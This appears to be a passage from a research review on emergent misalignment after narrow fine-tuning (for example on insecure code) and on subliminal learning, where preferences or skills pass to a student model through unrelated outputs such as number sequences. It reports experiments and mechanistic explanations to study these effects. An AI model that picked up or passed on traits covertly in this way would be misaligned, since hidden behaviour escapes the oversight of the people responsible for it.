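However, models trained on the educational control data sometimes give misaligned answers too. GPT-4.1 models trained on educational code did so at a significant rate on some questions when the questions had a classroom framing like the training examples. GPT-4o models showed no comparable increase. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also cites a study of openly available models in which the educational version was significantly more misaligned than the model before fine-tuning.

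Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the main effect in GPT-4o, then tested 12 openly available models with up to 671 billion weights. Each model completed 240 neutral sentences three times, and another language model scored the answers. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code than on secure code in both runs. Three others showed the effect in one run. Larger models tended to be more susceptible (r = 0.67), but 13 models is a small sample.

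The fine-tuning data matters as well as the model's size. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on insecure code produced no misalignment, but fine-tuning it on medical data produced misalignment in about 42% of answers.

#### Why would bad code affect other answers?

One explanation is that the model already had a general feature associated with harmful or deceptive text, and fine-tuning strengthened it. The linear network with one strong and one weak input is a simple model of this. If the general feature affects the new behaviour more strongly than a feature specific to code does, it will account for most of the change, as the stronger input did. Fine-tuning will then also change any unrelated answer that depends on the general feature, even though no training example demonstrated that change.

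Two 2025 studies are consistent with this. Giordani and colleagues, cited by Schreiber and Goldstein, found that the activations of misaligned models shared a direction with those of the original model, with a cosine similarity of 0.90. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Arturi and colleagues found that training on different harmful tasks changed the weights in overlapping directions, but they used models with 7 to 8 billion weights, a size at which Schreiber and Goldstein found no consistent misalignment.

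Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's activations on test questions before narrow fine-tuning. These activations helped predict how misaligned the model's answers to particular questions would be after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations for training prompts and test questions in partly overlapping directions.

But a shared direction could be readable without affecting the model's answers, so these comparisons are open to the same objection as a successful probe. Interventions are better evidence. Dunefsky and Cohan reported in 2025 that adding a single vector to a model's activations was enough to produce broad misalignment. Casademunt and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models by blocking selected internal features during fine-tuning. These results make it likely that general features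 contribute to emergent misalignment, though a vector that can produce a behaviour isn't necessarily the one through which fine-tuning produces it.

The timing doesn't fit the simple model well, because in that model answers to unrelated questions shift in step with progress on the coding task. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned 93% of the coding task, on average, at the last saved point before misalignment became statistically significant. Perhaps the general feature has to pass some threshold before it changes the text a model produces, or perhaps a shift was already there but was too small for the test to detect. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early avoided a significant effect while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

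### Learning digits from outputs that have nothing to do with digits

Fine-tuning on a narrow task uses examples of a recognisably bad behaviour, but a network can also learn a task from training targets with no apparent connection to it. Cloud and colleagues showed this in another experiment from 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Two small networks start with identical random weights. Each has two hidden layers of 256 units and 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three with no assigned meaning. One network, the teacher, learns to classify handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. The other, the student, trains only on images of random noise and learns to reproduce the teacher's other three outputs.

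Kitkana and Arora then tested the student's ten outputs for digits, which had not been trained. On average, these outputs classified 55.28% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 26% to 76%. Cloud and colleagues originally reported over 50%.

The student learns about digits from the teacher's three extra outputs, not from the noise itself. Training changed the teacher's hidden layers, and the extra outputs are computed from those layers using their random starting weights. The outputs therefore carry traces of what the teacher learned, much as a random projection preserves information without being designed to.

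#### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a single small training step, and for squared error the argument is short. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\Delta$ the small change that training makes to the teacher's weights. For a given noise image, let $J$ be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each meaningless output at $\theta_0$. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the student's weights by

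$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^\top J\Delta,$$

and the dot product of the two changes is

$$\Delta\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0.$$

The student's step therefore can't point away from the teacher's, for any image and any outputs. If $\Delta$ was a gradient step on the digit task, the student's step also lowers its error on digits or leaves it unchanged.

The argument fails if the two networks start from different weights. The gap between their outputs then comes largely from their different random starts, so closing it need not make the student better at recognising digits.

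Real training takes many steps, which the theorem doesn't cover. Kitkana and Arora found that the student's updates still helped with digits on 78% of steps. The gradients for matching the teacher and classifying digits were only slightly aligned, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, or an angle of about 89.6°. To test whether this slight alignment mattered, they removed the part of each update that helped with digits. The student matched the teacher's meaningless outputs just as well as before, but its accuracy on digits dropped to 10.14%. Because this experiment changed the training itself, it gives much stronger evidence of cause than the similarity alone.

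In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) used a network with one hidden layer to compare students with and without the shared start.

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
| Same start, training only the hidden layer | 73.11% |
| Same start, training only the meaningless outputs' weights | 8.37% |
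| No training | 8.37% |

The last two figures had to be equal, because a student whose hidden layer and digit outputs are fixed can't change its answers. The second row is more informative, and Li, Ying and colleagues conclude that a shared start is strictly necessary.

Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, dispute this. They gave the student new random weights in some layers and kept the teacher's starting weights in the others. When the hidden layers had new weights, the student still learned to classify digits better than chance, provided there were enough meaningless outputs. This worked even if the student had an extra hidden layer or was a convolutional network. The student never beat guessing when the digit outputs had new weights, and it did very poorly when the meaningless outputs had them.

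The two results are compatible if Li, Ying and colleagues' second student had different weights in every layer, including the output layers. In that case, we can't tell from its failure which layer mattered. Brockers and colleagues' explanation is that the meaningless outputs give the student a fixed projection of the teacher's last hidden layer. With enough projections and enough noise images, the student can reconstruct that layer from different starting weights. But the student's digit outputs receive no training, so they work only if they already fit the teacher's representation. The theorem gives a sufficient condition for a student to move towards its teacher, and these experiments suggest that sharing the output layers can be enough.

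### Preferences passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues found a similar effect in language models. They had a teacher model with a preference for some animal write sequences of numbers, discarded anything except numbers, and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When Li, Ying and colleagues repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B and a preference for cats, the student named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1% of answers, compared with 3.1% for the original model and 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

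Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect less reliable. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, they attribute it to LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction. They found that the effect was strongest when the correction had an intermediate rank (a limit on how complicated it can be), and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the prompt. When the preference was for wolves, one student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the instructions used in training, but in only 12.9% without them. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

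The claim about LoRA seems too strong. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer in a small language model, Pythia-160M, when they fine-tuned all its weights with plain gradient descent. Nief and colleagues used larger models, so both papers may be right about the models they tested.

Tang and colleagues also tested which shared properties the effect requires. They counted the runs in which a student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. For those runs, they measured how much the student's preference exceeded that of its matched control.

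| Pythia teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared starting weights are therefore not necessary here either, but transfer is far weaker without them. The last column makes the weaker conditions look stronger than they are, because it leaves out runs with no detectable effect. In OLMo, another family of models, a student with different starting weights but the same training text did slightly better than one with the same starting weights but different text. Learning from similar text may give models enough common structure to partly make up for different starting weights.

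Transfer between different models was more consistent when students learned from the teacher's full next-word probabilities. But those probabilities cover animal names, so it is less clear that they are unrelated to the preference. When Tang and colleagues excluded animal names, transfer from Pythia-160M to a larger Pythia model almost disappeared.

It is also unclear which property of the numbers transmits the preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compares the teacher to a random network, partly because shuffling the numbers had eliminated the effect in earlier work. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared just as often but in no meaningful order. This preserved 40 to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models but only 5 to 36% in OLMo models, so how much the order matters apparently differs between models.

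### From small classifiers to language models

The mechanism probably differs between digit classifiers and language models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that a language-model student learns something close to a fixed vector added to its activations, which shifts its answers towards the preference. When the experimenters let the digit student learn only such constant additions, its accuracy stayed near 10%. A digit student starts with random weights and has to build features that recognise digits, whereas a language model already represents cats and wolves, so a small change to its activations may be enough to shift its preference.

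The idea that fine-tuning redirects existing features also fits how the effect develops. Tang and colleagues trained students from many stages of Pythia's pretraining, the initial training on general text. With number sequences, models became better at both passing on a preference and acquiring one during pretraining, though the two abilities didn't always grow together. There would be less reason to expect this if only the shared random weights mattered.

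Redirection can't easily explain every result, though. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher had learned an arbitrary rule that turns four whole numbers into four others. A student trained subliminally made smaller errors than the original model did with any of the prompts tested, including one with 128 worked examples. The rule is unlikely to have appeared in pretraining, so the student seems to have learned something new. But the comparison is weak, because with every prompt the original model did worse than always guessing the average answer.

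Pretraining also changes which features count as unrelated to the original task. A gender classifier predicts one narrow label, so we can ask whether a feature is independent of it. A language model learns to predict an enormous variety of text, some of it hostile or deceptive, so representing such text is part of its original task. We should therefore expect the model to have features for hostile or deceptive text. Emergent misalignment is unexpected because training on code makes these features affect the model's answers on other topics.

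To test whether a network of any size uses a feature, the experimenter has to change the feature and watch the output. But a random network is not the right baseline for measuring what fine-tuning added to a pretrained model. For that, we need the same model before fine-tuning and another copy fine-tuned on comparable data without the trait being studied, such as secure code or numbers from an unbiased teacher model.
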